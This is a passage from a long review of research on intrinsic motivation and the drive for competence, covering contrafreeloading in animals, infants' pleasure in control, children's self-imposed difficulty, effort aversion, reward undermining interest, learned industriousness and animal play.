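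Coburn and Tarte (1976), in *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, avoided the problem by using eight rats that had never been trained to press a bar. After weaning, the rats spent 39 days in either rich or bare surroundings, then lived for 25 or 30 days in chambers where they could press for pellets or take them free. The rats from bare surroundings soon learned to press and kept preferring earned food, while the others never learned. This fits Deci and Ryan's suspicion that unusually strong striving compensates for earlier deprivation. The evidence is slight, though, because there were only eight rats and those from rich surroundings pressed so rarely that they hardly had a chance to compare earned food with free food. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* provides contrary evidence from grey parrots, in which birds that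 damage their own feathers, often a sign of poor welfare, worked less for food than healthy ones did.

The best-developed explanation is a version of delayed benefit. Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997), in *Free Food or Earned Food?*, reviewed the experiments and proposed that animals that work for food are gathering information. In the wild, a rich patch of food eventually runs out, and an animal that has kept sampling other patches knows where to go next. Hungry animals should be less willing to spend time sampling, and they do contrafreeload less. Animals also contrafreeload less when the work is harder, and more when they have had little stimulation. The behavior of Mongolian gerbils fits the account particularly well. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* describes an experiment in which the gerbils preferred food that was hard to reach when it was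 hidden, but took the easy food when they could see both.

Gaining information cannot explain everything that parrots do. Smith, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*, tested eight kea, a playful parrot from New Zealand. The experimenter showed a bird two pieces of food, placed them in transparent cups, one with a lid and one without, and let the bird have only one. Because the bird could see both pieces, it learned nothing about the food by removing the lid. All the birds liked beef fat best, then hazelnut, then sultanas, so the researchers could vary what a bird gave up by choosing the lid. In a second experiment, they offered two walnut halves, one in its shell and one without. An earlier experiment had given Grey parrots the same choices.

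| Choice | How often the kea chose to work | Grey parrots |
|---|---|---|
| Better food under the lid, worse food free | 90% of trials (83–97% for individual birds) | About 90% for three birds, 67% for one |
| Same food in both cups | 44% (39–50%) | 87% for one bird, 26–36% for three |
| Worse food under the lid, better food free | 8% (0–17%) | Similar to the kea |
| Walnut in its shell or without it | 8% (0–25%) | Two of five birds preferred the shell, one chose at chance |

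The second row is the usual test of contrafreeloading. A bird that disliked the work would almost never choose the lid, and one that enjoyed it would usually choose the lid. The kea chose almost at random, which suggests that removing a lid is so little trouble that they hardly cared either way.

Other trials give better evidence that the activity had some appeal. Before the main experiment, when both cups were empty, the kea chose the lidded one in 107 of 160 trials. Later, three of the eight removed the lid from an empty cup at least half the time, even though the other cup held a freely available sultana. Those three birds valued removing a lid about as much as the food they liked least, but much less than a better piece of food (third row). Their interest also did not reliably fade over more than 300 trials, although it should have if they were only exploring the cups.

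Smith and colleagues suspected that contrafreeloading is a form of play, so the playful kea should do more of it than Grey parrots, which play less with objects. With identical food in both cups, a typical kea worked more often than a typical Grey. But one Grey that worked unusually often raised its group's average to about 45 per cent, no lower than the kea's. With walnuts, the Greys worked more. Greys crack nuts in the wild and kea seldom do, so each species may like particular activities that suit its way of life rather than work in general.

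Cats show hardly any preference for working for their food. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, recruited 20 cats from single-cat homes and let them get used to a puzzle that required scooping food out with a paw. Three refused to eat from it. The other 17 had ten sessions of up to half an hour, with equal amounts of their normal food in the puzzle and on a tray of the same shape. None ate more from the puzzle than from the tray. Eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle, and two of those ate none. Four cats ate nearly as much from the puzzle as from the tray, but they also finished most of the food on offer, so they may have been eating whatever was available.

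An earlier experiment on six cats had found the same, but those cats were underfed, and hunger reduces contrafreeloading. Delgado and colleagues avoided this problem by testing normally fed cats at home. They suggest that cats, which often lie in wait for prey, have less use for information about where food is than animals that search for food. Pet dogs fall somewhere in between, since *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* reports that they were willing to work for food but did not prefer to.

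Hunger cannot explain why an animal works for food when identical food is free, because the free food satisfies it just as well. The kea were also unlikely to be working for information about food, because the cups were transparent. A learned association between handling objects and getting food is harder to rule out, because these kea had taken part in earlier experiments and had probably obtained food by handling objects all their lives. They may also have been bored, even though their enclosure was large and naturalistic. The differences between species weaken the claim that all animals like to work, but we would expect such differences if selection had given each species a taste for the kinds of activity that were useful to its ancestors.

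### The mood of crows after using tools

An animal may choose to work without enjoying it. McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Behave Optimistically after Using Tools*, looked for a sign of enjoyment in a species that makes and uses tools in the wild. They taught crows that a box held a large food reward in one place and a small one in another. They then put the box halfway between the two places and timed how long a crow took to approach it. Animals in a good mood tend to treat an ambiguous signal as a promising one, so a quick approach suggests a good mood.

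The crows approached the ambiguous box faster after extracting food with a tool than after getting food without one. To test whether effort alone could explain this, the researchers also compared easy and effortful ways of getting food without a tool. The extra effort did not make the crows more optimistic, so the effect apparently came from something about using the tool.

Comparing meals with and without a tool rules out the food as the cause of the better mood, and the second comparison rules out effort, but neither rules out the bird's past experience with tools. A wild crow may have used sticks to pull grubs out of wood for years, and handling a stick might improve its mood because sticks have so often led to food. The crows also got food with the tool in the experiment, so nobody knows whether the better mood would last if using sticks produced no food for a long time. The study is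 still quite strong evidence of a motive for tool use, because a crow that feels better after using a tool has a reason to use one again apart from the food.

### Infants who can make things happen

Young infants have had less time than crows or laboratory rats to learn that handling objects leads to food. Rovee and Rovee (1969), in *Conjugate Reinforcement of Infant Exploratory Behavior*, ran a ribbon from the ankle of babies about ten weeks old to a mobile above the cot, so that harder kicking made the mobile move more. Within minutes the babies kicked two or three times as often as before. Babies who saw the mobile move regardless of what they did showed no such increase, so excitement at the sight of it does not explain the extra kicking.

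John Watson's *Smiling, Cooing, and "The Game"* (1972) describes experiments which suggest that babies move a mobile partly because they enjoy controlling it, and not only to see it move, the way a rat presses a bar to get pellets. Eight-week-old babies spent ten minutes a day for two weeks under a mobile at home. Some could turn it by pressing their heads into a pillow, while for others it turned by itself or stayed still. After several days, the babies with control began to smile and coo at the mobile much more than the others did. Babies whose mobile turned by itself also saw it move, so the difference is evidence that the pleasure came largely from causing the movement.

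Losing control has the opposite effect. In *Violation of Expectancy, Loss of Control, and Anger Expressions in Young Infants*, Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan (1990) tied a string to the arms of babies between two and eight months old. Pulling the string brought up a picture and music. When the researchers disconnected it, the babies pulled harder and their faces showed anger. But the babies had also been enjoying the picture and music, so some of the anger may have been about losing those.

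These results make it unlikely that the pleasure of having an effect is only a secondary reward derived from food, but they don't show what function the pleasure has. Watson proposed that babies respond socially to whatever reacts to them, and that people become important to babies partly by playing this game of action and response. If so, selection may have favoured the pleasure of control because it attaches babies to their carers, with manual skill as a side benefit. The pleasure would then have a function from the first weeks of life, though not the one White had in mind.

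Morgan and his colleagues' mastery motivation tasks test older children, usually with puzzles, shape sorters and toys that do something when worked correctly. The examiner demonstrates a toy and then lets the child work at it without help. An observer divides the session into short intervals, often of 15 seconds, counts those in which the child is trying to solve the task, and notes signs of pleasure. In *Association between Mastery Motivation, Executive Function, and Daily Participation of Young Children*, Lin, Lin and Wang (2024) matched 26 children who had developmental delays with 26 typically developing children of the same sex and mental age. A therapist tested each child's development to set the difficulty of the first task. Meanwhile, the mother sat in the same room with her back to the child and filled in questionnaires.

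Setting the difficulty for each child largely rules out differences in ability, and having the mother turn away reduces the chance that the child is working for her approval. But the examiner remains in the room, and the child may have learned at home that adults like to see things finished. In the questionnaires, mothers who rated their children as more persistent and as taking more pleasure in mastery also rated them as taking part more in everyday activities. This is what a delayed benefit would look like early on. But Lin and colleagues measured everything at one time, and both ratings came from the same mother, so persistence may not be the cause.

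### Preschoolers who make a task harder

The tasks given to infants offer no easier alternative. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, gave preschool children such an alternative and found that many declined it, though mostly when they were playing.

Chu and Schulz began with 24 children aged three to six, who watched three stories in which two characters had the same job. In one story, one character picked up sticks from the ground while the other jumped for sticks on a tree. In another, one ran straight to a box and the other hopped to it in a spiral. The experimenter explained that one of the two was playing and asked which. Fourteen children picked the inefficient character every time, and nine did so in two stories out of three. Chu and Schulz treat this result as only suggestive, because the inefficient actions were also more eye-catching and the experimenter knew which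 answer to expect.

In Experiment 2, 38 children aged four and five fetched things themselves. One room had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils stuck to the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. The other had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. Each child went into one room to help the experimenter, who said she needed a pencil or some stickers. In the other room, the child was free to "play a game" of getting the items there. Half the children helped first and half played first.

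Of the 38 children, 31 took the easy option when helping, but 25 took a needlessly effortful one when playing. The difference was clearest with the stickers, where 12 of 19 children took a detour or hopped in play and none did so when helping. With the pencils, 13 of 19 reached for the wall in play and 7 of 19 did so when helping, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall difference was just as large on the first request, when 14 of 19 players and 2 of 19 helpers chose a needlessly effortful action. The children had nothing to compare that request with, which suggests that they were not just responding to the contrast between the two requests.

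The players were efficient once they had chosen a way of doing the task that took extra effort. All 13 who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, straying no more than a hand's width to the side. Of the 12 who did not go straight to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral, and the other left it for only a few steps. Some added difficulties. Six went round the spiral twice, one went round five times and one walked it backwards. Another child knocked down a second pencil with the first. Chu and Schulz call this behaviour conditionally rational, meaning efficient given the effort and rewards the child has set for the game.

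Children might try harder to save effort when an adult needs something, so in Experiment 3 they needed the object for their own enjoyment. Each child had to find either a ball to roll down a ramp or the button that played music and made a toy robot dance. The ball could be in a single drawer or in one of 12, and the button could be on a toy with two buttons or one with eight. The object was equally likely to be in either place, so it made sense to search the one with fewer options first. The experimenter then proposed a game of hide-and-seek with the other set of materials and asked where the child would like to play. Before the search began, she also asked which place would be easier if the child really wanted to find the object.

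| Children | Chose the larger place when they needed the object | Chose the larger place in play | Knew that the smaller place was easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 4–5, original experiment | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Aged 4–5, repeat | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Aged 3 | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 | 12 of 29 |

Most of the older children who chose the larger place in play knew it was harder (15 of 24 in the original experiment and 21 of 30 in the repeat). The three-year-olds preferred the larger place in both situations. They may not have understood the difference in effort, or may have treated everything as play. But even they searched in an orderly way. Of the 22 children of all ages who chose the eight-button toy and did not find the music on the first press, 18 tried the buttons in order around the circle.

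Experiment 3 has two weaknesses that Experiment 2 doesn't. The game always came after the useful search, so some children may have picked the 12 drawers for variety. Hide-and-seek with a single drawer is also barely a game, because the child knows where the ball is before starting. Choosing the 12 drawers may therefore show only that children want a game to last.

The experiments rule out several simple explanations of the needless effort. The older children were not behaving randomly, since they knew an easier way and used it when they wanted the result. The large set of drawers was not irresistible either, since most of these children avoided it when they needed the ball. A more serious possibility is that the children were trying to please an adult, because the experimenter had told them to play, and a child may think that playing a game means obeying odd rules. Chu and Schulz reply that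 the children made up the rules on the spot, and that the parent and the experimenter stayed out of the sticker room.

It is less clear that the children were seeking competence. Jumping for a pencil takes some skill, but walking round a spiral five times takes patience more than skill, and a four-year-old learns little from opening drawers. A desire to become more capable would not explain those choices well. Chu and Schulz also doubt that the reward of such play comes from learning. They suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that people enjoy inventing problems and thinking within them, and that this may eventually produce ideas that a more practical search would miss. An experiment lasting a few minutes could neither confirm nor rule out such a delayed and general benefit. They also point out that few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun, so a child may enjoy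 a difficulty mainly because they chose it.

### Adults choosing what to practise

With adults, researchers can ask more precisely whether people prefer to do well or to improve. In *Humans Monitor Learning Progress in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave nearly 400 people four guessing games about imaginary monsters. The games ranged from easy to hard, and one was random, so nobody could get better at it. After trying each game, people chose which to play on each of the next few hundred turns. Some expected a test at the end, while others could play as they liked.

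The researchers then looked for the rule that best predicted the choices. In simplified form, they gave each game i a value

U(i) = a × PC(i) + b × LP(i)

where PC is the share of recent answers that were correct, LP is learning progress, the recent change in that share, and a and b are weights estimated from each person's choices. The higher the value of a game, the more likely the person is to choose it. A pure taste for performance means a positive a and a b of zero, and a pure taste for growth means the reverse. Someone with a taste for growth should leave the random game as well as any mastered one, because the share of correct answers there merely fluctuates around one half.

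On the whole, people used their success rate to avoid the easy games, and the models that included learning progress predicted their choices best. So task performance alone poorly explains what people seek when they can choose freely, even though most questionnaires about competence measure little else. The desire to improve is also self-limiting to some extent, because it leads people to avoid games they can't learn from.

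People can also judge their progress at something they have not yet tried. For example, a cook who learns to make the filling for a layered cake will find the whole cake easier, even without having attempted it. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) gave 175 people a set of goals, some of which built on others, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*. This kind of hidden progress influenced which goals people chose next. The influence varied between people, partly according to whether they had noticed how the goals fitted together.

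People may also work in order to be able to do more later. Researchers call this ability empowerment, roughly the number of different outcomes a person or program could bring about from its present position. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues studied its role in the records of 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2* (*Empowerment Contributes to Exploration Behaviour in a Creative Video Game*, 2023). Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine things in pairs to make up to 720 objects. A player who wanted only to make something new would try whichever pair seemed most likely to work. A player who wanted empowerment would also consider how many further combinations the product might allow, and would value a versatile object, such as a human, above one that cannot be combined further.

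The players' choices fitted a mixture of the two motives. Players no longer preferred versatile objects in a version of the game without meaningful names and pictures. A habit of clicking on certain positions or combining the newest object can't explain the original preference, because players could have kept such habits in the altered version. They were evidently using their knowledge of the real world to guess what an object would be good for.

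Money does not explain these choices well, because nobody pays people to play *Little Alchemy 2*, and the participants with no test to prepare for had no obvious reason to prefer one monster game over another. Status also seems unlikely, at least as a conscious aim, since there was hardly anyone to impress. Learned association is much harder to rule out in adults than in infants, because anyone who has been through school has had years of praise for improving and could have come to enjoy improvement for that reason. It is also unclear whether the players valued empowerment for its own sake, since the game consists of discovering objects and versatile objects help a player discover more of them. A player who still wanted versatile objects after finding all 720 would be better evidence, but the game has nothing left to discover at that point.

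## Laboratory evidence on the limits of the drive and on how training changes it

People and other animals often work at things when they don't have to, but most experiments end before showing what would make them stop. People may stop because practice becomes too unpleasant, or because they have gained enough competence for the time being, the way a meal ends hunger. Payment may also increase or decrease someone's desire to practise.

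### The unpleasantness of effort

Under Hull's "law of less work", an animal that can get the same reward in two ways gradually comes to choose the one that takes less work. Later research on people's choices has mostly supported this. Under some conditions, people even accept physical pain to avoid a demanding mental task. But choices do not show how effort feels, so David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, combined 170 studies in which people rated a task right after doing it.

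All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire. On two of its items, participants rated from 0 to 100 how hard they had to work to reach their level of performance, and how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt. David and colleagues call the second rating negative affect. The 4,670 participants did 358 tasks between them, and included surgeons operating on patients, fighter pilots in simulators and people escaping from a virtual prison.

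Average negative affect was 0.85 points higher for each additional point of average effort (95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). Harder tasks therefore felt worse than easier ones, but the average rating for negative affect was only 34.6, so mental work was not generally miserable.

David and colleagues looked for a U-shaped relationship, in which the easiest tasks would be unpleasant too, and found no clear sign of one. The easiest tasks should have been unpleasant if people took on challenges mainly to escape boredom. This is only weak evidence against the boredom explanation, because the questionnaire has no questions about boredom.

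They also expected effort to feel less unpleasant to people who had often been rewarded for it, and in tasks that gave people some control or feedback. Yet of the 15 features they examined, only continent made a significant difference. The link between effort and unpleasantness was weaker in Asia than in Europe or North America, though still positive. Some comparisons were imprecise. For university education, the estimated difference in slope was 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.61, so education could matter a good deal without the analysis detecting it.

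David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently aversive. They suggest that millions of people play chess despite the effort because the game's rewards, including a feeling of mastery, outweigh it. On this view, people who especially like thinking either value the rewards more or get them more often.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, call this conclusion premature. They argue that the effort item measures how difficult a task is, when it should measure how intensely someone is thinking. A person who fails repeatedly at a badly designed task will report both hard work and annoyance, whereas someone absorbed in a problem may think intensely without finding it hard. They also doubt that the tasks included thinking that people started of their own accord, for which theories of intrinsic motivation predict that more effort goes with less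 unpleasantness.

David and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that people should be more intrinsically motivated when a task gives them control, feedback or company, but that none of these weakened the link between effort and unpleasant feeling. This only partly answers the objection, since choosing a route in a driving simulator is very different from choosing to spend the winter on a difficult piano passage. The data are also correlations between group averages, so they cannot show whether effort causes the unpleasant feeling or whether frustrated people infer that they must have been working hard.

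If effort is unpleasant, that unpleasantness limits the drive for competence, but it doesn't necessarily stop people once they have enough skill. They may give up long before that because the work is too hard, or continue long afterwards because it has become easy. Effort aversion also makes it more informative when people persist without external reward. A man who spends his evenings on unpleasant exercises for no pay must be getting something that makes up for the effort, and mastery is an obvious candidate.

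### Valuing effort and valuing what it produces

Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, tried to reconcile the avoidance of effort with the many cases in which people and animals seem to value it. People will pay more for furniture they have assembled themselves than for the same furniture ready-made. Rats, starlings and locusts value food more when they have worked hard for it. Mountaineers say they value climbing because it is arduous.

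These examples involve two kinds of value that are easy to confuse. A person may value effort itself, or may value the result more because it took effort. Inzlicht and colleagues separate them by writing the expected value of making a certain effort as

EV(effort) = Σ Pr(outcome | effort) × Value(outcome) + Value(effort)

The sum multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, given how hard the person tries. The last term is the value of the effort itself, which equals its reward minus its cost and does not depend on whether the person succeeds. If effort instead makes the result more valuable, the value of each outcome becomes

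Value(outcome) + w × effort × Value(outcome)

where w measures how much the person's valuation responds to effort.

Suppose playing the difficult passage is worth 10 to the player, w is 0.1 and his effort is 5. Success is then worth 10 + 0.1 × 5 × 10 = 15. If he has no chance of succeeding, he has no reason to try. But if effort itself brings a reward of 3 and a burden of 2, he gains 1 by practising even a passage he will never be able to play.

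A task that people know to be impossible can therefore help distinguish working for success from working for the pleasure of exertion. David and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which Richter and his co-authors gave people a mental task at one of four levels of difficulty and measured their cardiovascular response. Effort rose with difficulty over the first three levels, but people did not try hard at the impossible level, so they were evidently working for success. The persistence of children with Harter's unsolvable puzzles is consistent with this, because the children did not know that the puzzles could not be solved.

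Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that there is more evidence for valuing the products of effort than for valuing effort itself. Animals may value food more after working for it simply because the work leaves them tired and hungry, which makes the food seem better by contrast. Neither this effect nor people's liking for furniture they have built requires a desire for greater skill. But competence is also a product of effort, so someone can badly want to master the piano while disliking the practice.

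### Whether competence satisfies like food

Going without food increases the desire for it, and eating reduces that desire. If the need for competence worked the same way, people would seek competence more after failing and less after succeeding.

Some evidence supports the effect of deprivation. Kennon Sheldon and Alexander Gunz reported in 2009 that people who felt short of competence tended to want more of it. This fits the preference for earned food among rats from bare cages. But people who want competence may not work for it, and failure can also discourage them. Radel and colleagues found in 2013 that people who had lost their sense of autonomy were more likely to try to regain it if they still felt competent.

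In 2017, Fang and colleagues found a U-shaped relationship between people's frustration at one activity and their intrinsic motivation for the next, with motivation higher after slight or severe frustration than after moderate frustration. The rise after severe frustration resembles hunger, since people who have been made to feel incompetent may be eager to prove themselves elsewhere. But the comparison with hunger doesn't fit the high motivation of people who were hardly frustrated, because they should have needed competence least.

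Praise for competence also doesn't reduce interest in a task the way eating reduces hunger. In a 1971 experiment by Edward Deci, students solved puzzles in three sessions, and some heard that they had done very well or were making good progress with a hard puzzle. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico report in *Beyond Reinforcement* that these students stayed interested in the puzzles during breaks, while unpraised students lost some interest. If competence satisfied people as food does, the praised students should have lost interest instead. The groups were small and differed from the start, so the result needs support from other experiments on praise, most of which had similar results.

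People eventually stop during a single session. Inzlicht and colleagues note that willingness to make an effort declines with time on a task, though researchers disagree about how soon. Fatigue alone could explain this, even if the need for competence is not satiated. An experimenter could distinguish fatigue from satiation by offering people who have stopped a different, less tiring skill to learn. Those who were only tired of the first task might accept, but those whose need for competence was satiated should refuse.

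The evidence therefore suggests that feeling incompetent can increase the desire for competence, but it does not suggest that success reliably ends that desire. This is compatible with White's view that the drive has no overall stopping point. None of these studies involved people who had reached sufficient skill, so they do not establish whether people stop seeking competence once they reach it.

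### When payment weakens interest

Harlow's finding that food made monkeys worse at puzzles raised the possibility that rewards interfere with competence motivation. Deci tested this on people by giving 24 students interesting three-dimensional puzzles in three sessions on separate days. In the middle of each session he left the room for eight minutes, and the students could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever else they liked. An observer secretly recorded how long they spent on the puzzles.

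In the second session, half the students received a dollar for every puzzle they solved. In the third, Deci told them there was no money left to pay them. If payment had simply added to their intrinsic interest, that interest would have returned to its original level when the payment stopped. Deci predicted that it would fall below that level. Both groups spent less time on the puzzles in the last break than in the first. The drop was larger among the students who had been paid, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

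His second experiment took place at a student newspaper with two teams of four headline writers. One team earned 50 cents per headline for three weeks. After the payments ended, that team hardly got faster, while the unpaid team kept improving its speed. With only one team in each condition, any other difference between the teams could have caused this. Speed is also an indirect measure of interest, since people may write headlines quickly to leave sooner.

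Ryan and colleagues agree that the 1971 experiments were too small and would probably not be published today. Deci's method of watching what people do in a free period lasted, and other researchers used it with larger groups. In a 1973 experiment, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised some children a "good player award" for drawing. Days later, those children spent less of their free time drawing than children who had never heard of an award. Deci found in 1972 that paying people just for turning up did not reduce their interest, so money as such was not responsible for the loss of interest.

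Deci's explanation was that a reward has a controlling side and an informative side. A student who earns a dollar per puzzle may start to feel that the dollar is the reason for solving it, which weakens the student's sense of autonomy. People mainly take praise as evidence that they are competent. If Deci was right, payment makes a particular activity a less satisfying way of meeting people's needs but does not reduce their need for competence, so they may look for competence elsewhere.

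Judy Cameron and David Pierce disputed how general the effect is. In a 1994 meta-analysis, they concluded that rewards do little harm, and in 1996 Cameron and Robert Eisenberger suggested that the harm was largely a myth. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with a meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments. They found that tangible rewards reduced later interest when people expected them and had to do the task to get them. Unexpected rewards did not reduce it, and praise tended to increase it. The three attributed the earlier result to wrong numbers and misclassified studies. Ryan, who co-wrote the reanalysis, and his colleagues think it settled the matter.

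The dispute continued in 2001, when Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko published another meta-analysis. They found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. For interesting tasks, tangible rewards reduced interest when people expected them and the rewards depended only loosely on performance. Rewards closely tied to performance did not reduce interest, and sometimes increased it. The two sides agree that some rewards weaken interest in activities people already enjoy, but they disagree about rewards for good performance.

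A brain-imaging experiment by Murayama and colleagues in 2010 bears on that disagreement. Participants played an enjoyable stopwatch game in a scanner. Half knew they would earn money for each success. The others received a comparable sum as a surprise after the first session. In a second session, nobody could earn money for success. The people who had been paid for performance spent less of their free time playing the game than the others did, contrary to what Cameron and her colleagues would expect.

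During the first session, success produced more activity than failure in the striatum and midbrain, areas that respond to rewards. This was true even of people who expected no money, so the success itself seems to have been rewarding. In the second session, these areas were less active in people who had previously been paid for success than in the others. People with less activity there also tended to play less in their free time. Payment may have taken away some of the pleasure of the game, as Deci suggested, or people may have been disappointed that success no longer brought money. Disappointment might wear off in a week, while a loss of intrinsic interest might not, but the experiment was too short to tell.

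The undermining effect also shows where the boxes agent is an inadequate model of people. Giving that agent extra food for a while and then stopping would not change its reward for opening boxes. But people's interest in an activity depends partly on why they think they are doing it. They may still have a fixed, built-in taste for competence, but it can't be the only thing that determines whether they practise.

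### Learning to seek effort

Payment might also have the opposite effect. The American personality psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that a motive can become independent of the need it grew from, and called this functional autonomy. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea after retiring comfortably on land. A craftsman who learned to do careful work to keep his customers goes on doing it when his income no longer depends on such care. Allport thought that adult motives were often of this kind, so tracing them back to childhood needs would not explain why they persist.

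Allport's examples describe the change but don't explain how it happens. Eisenberger, who later joined Cameron in disputing the undermining effect, proposed a mechanism he called learned industriousness. If hard work regularly comes before a large reward, the feeling of effort comes to signal that a reward is coming. Effort then acquires some of the reward's value, or at least becomes less unpleasant. *Training Willpower*, a review of ways to make people more willing to exert themselves, gives the example of a child who wants praise and so learns to do a chore without complaining.

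The theory predicts that the effect will carry over to other kinds of work. In a 1979 experiment, Eisenberger and colleagues rewarded five rats for running back and forth in an alley five times, and another five for doing it once. The rats that had worked harder for each reward later put more effort into pressing a lever. David and colleagues, who describe the experiment, point out that Eisenberger's review of about 100 studies covered only behaviour, mostly that of hungry animals, so it cannot show that effort became pleasant. Similarly, Inzlicht and colleagues report that students and children rewarded for completing hard mental tasks persisted longer at unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones.

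Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, tested whether people would seek effort after rewards stopped. In the laboratory, 121 participants watched a sequence of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. The three-place version is much harder because it requires constantly updating three letters in memory. After each of 15 blocks, participants saw how much they had won, between 1 and 60 cents.

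For the experimental group, the harder versions paid more. Within each version, people whose hearts contracted more forcefully, a sign of greater effort, also earned more. The control group could win the same amounts, but a computer chose the amounts at random. After this training, which took about 15 minutes, everyone spent about 20 minutes solving 50 addition problems and could choose among five levels of difficulty. The researchers told them they would earn nothing for these problems and would not learn how well they had done.

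The people paid for effort chose an average difficulty level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 in the control group. The difference was significant after the researchers adjusted for how good people thought they were at mathematics (p = 0.029), but not quite without that adjustment (p = 0.055). The paid group did about as well as the control group on problems of the same difficulty, which suggests that its members were really trying.

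Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment online five times with 1,457 people, basing pay on difficulty alone. Only two of the five results were significant. Across all five experiments, the group averages differed by 0.22 standard deviations (d = 0.22). If the choices roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the experimental group would choose harder problems than a randomly chosen control about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

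The effect is small, but the training lasted only 12 to 15 minutes, which is short compared with years of school. The effect did not fade during the 50 problems. However, Clay and colleagues cannot rule out that people had briefly learned to favour whatever looked demanding, in which case the preference might have disappeared by the next day. Choosing a harder problem also does not prove that people enjoyed it. They may have wanted effort because it had become a signal of reward, without liking it any more than before. This would make their choices consistent with David and colleagues' finding that hard tasks feel unpleasant.

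Learned industriousness and the undermining effect are compatible for a similar reason. Payment might make someone less interested in the memory task but more willing to choose hard work in general. Clay and colleagues therefore tested people on a new task.

### When repeated effort does not transfer

Longer practice does not necessarily have a larger effect. Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues (2026), in *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, randomly assigned 34 young adults to intense jump training and 28 to their usual routine. The training group jumped for about 15 minutes three times a week and reached on average 92 per cent of their maximum heart rate. Before and after the eight weeks, everyone cycled at fixed intensities and then for ten minutes at an intensity they chose. While cycling, they rated how much they liked exerting themselves.

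The training had no detectable effect on how much people liked effort or how hard they chose to cycle. Average power in the free ride fell slightly in both groups, from about 155 to 151 watts with the training and from 146 to 141 watts without it. The statistical analysis favoured no effect over an effect, which is stronger evidence against an effect than a non-significant result alone would be.

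The experiment makes it less plausible that people come to like effort simply by exerting a lot of it. It is not a direct failure to replicate Clay and colleagues, because the participants did not earn more for trying harder. The jumping did not improve their overall fitness either, so their effort may have brought little reward of any kind. The sample was also probably too small to detect an effect as slight as the one found online.

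In an earlier study by Bernacer and colleagues, three months of gentle exercise did make effort weigh less heavily in the choices of people who had been inactive. But those choices were about the same sort of exercise, so the result does not show a general taste for effort. The participants may also have become fitter and so found the exercise less tiring.

David and colleagues' comparisons pose another problem for learned industriousness. Professionals doing a task they had trained for should have been rewarded for such effort many times, yet the link between effort and unpleasantness was no weaker for them. Clay and colleagues suggest that everyday rewards might not make effort less unpleasant because schools and employers usually reward success, and difficult tasks more often end in failure. People may therefore learn to associate effort with failure, which would make effort less attractive.

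### Why a learned reward should fade

Hull's rule that a secondary reward loses its power follows from a simple account of learning. Let V be the value that a signal has acquired, r the reward that actually follows it, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each experience, V changes by a fraction of the difference between what happened and what the learner expected:

V(n + 1) = V(n) + α × (r − V(n))

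If the reward stops, r is 0 and the value after n unrewarded experiences is V(0) × (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, about 35 per cent of the original value remains after 10 experiences, 12 per cent after 20 and 0.5 per cent after 50. A craftsman who valued careful work only because it brought customers should therefore lose interest fairly soon after the customers stop coming.

Under the formula, a learned motive can also last a long time without becoming independent. The value falls only when the person has the experience and no reward follows, so the retired sailor's longing for the sea may survive because he never goes back. An occasional reward keeps restoring the value. In practice, extinction is also slower after irregular rewards, because a person used to long gaps takes longer to notice that the rewards have ended. Most adults still get praise or money for their effort from time to time, so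 an industrious adult is not good evidence of a motive that no longer needs reward.

To demonstrate functional autonomy convincingly, researchers would have to reward participants for an activity they did not initially care about, then end the reward in a way they understood. Participants would have to continue in private, with attractive alternatives available, long after an ordinary signal trained with the same rewards had lost its value. Clay and colleagues ended the payments openly and assured participants that nobody could see their answers, but followed them for only about 20 minutes and did not compare effort with any other signal of reward.

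Even an experiment that lasted for years would have to rule out another source of pleasure. A craftsman becomes skilled while working for money, and exercising the skill may satisfy his inborn need for competence. He would then continue without pay because he had discovered a primary reward, not because a means had turned into an end. An experimenter could check this by paying people to train equally long on something that takes effort but no skill and has no interesting effects, such as squeezing a handle. If they kept squeezing it for years after the pay stopped, competence could hardly be the explanation. If people continued only the skilled activities without pay, Allport's examples would be evidence of how many different activities an inborn taste for competence can attach to.

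## Field studies of whether play pays

Biologists have followed some wild animals from infancy until they had young, long enough to detect a benefit that a laboratory session would miss. Most of this research concerns play, where a drive that exceeds its function should be easiest to find. Kunz, Falkner and colleagues (2024) report in *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* that wild unweaned orangutans spend about 15 to 45 per cent of their time playing alone. This play brings them no immediate food or safety, and it uses energy that they could put into growth.

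### A definition based on apparent uselessness

In 2005 Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, set out five criteria for play that many researchers now use. Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024), in *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*, summarise them. An animal is playing if its behaviour

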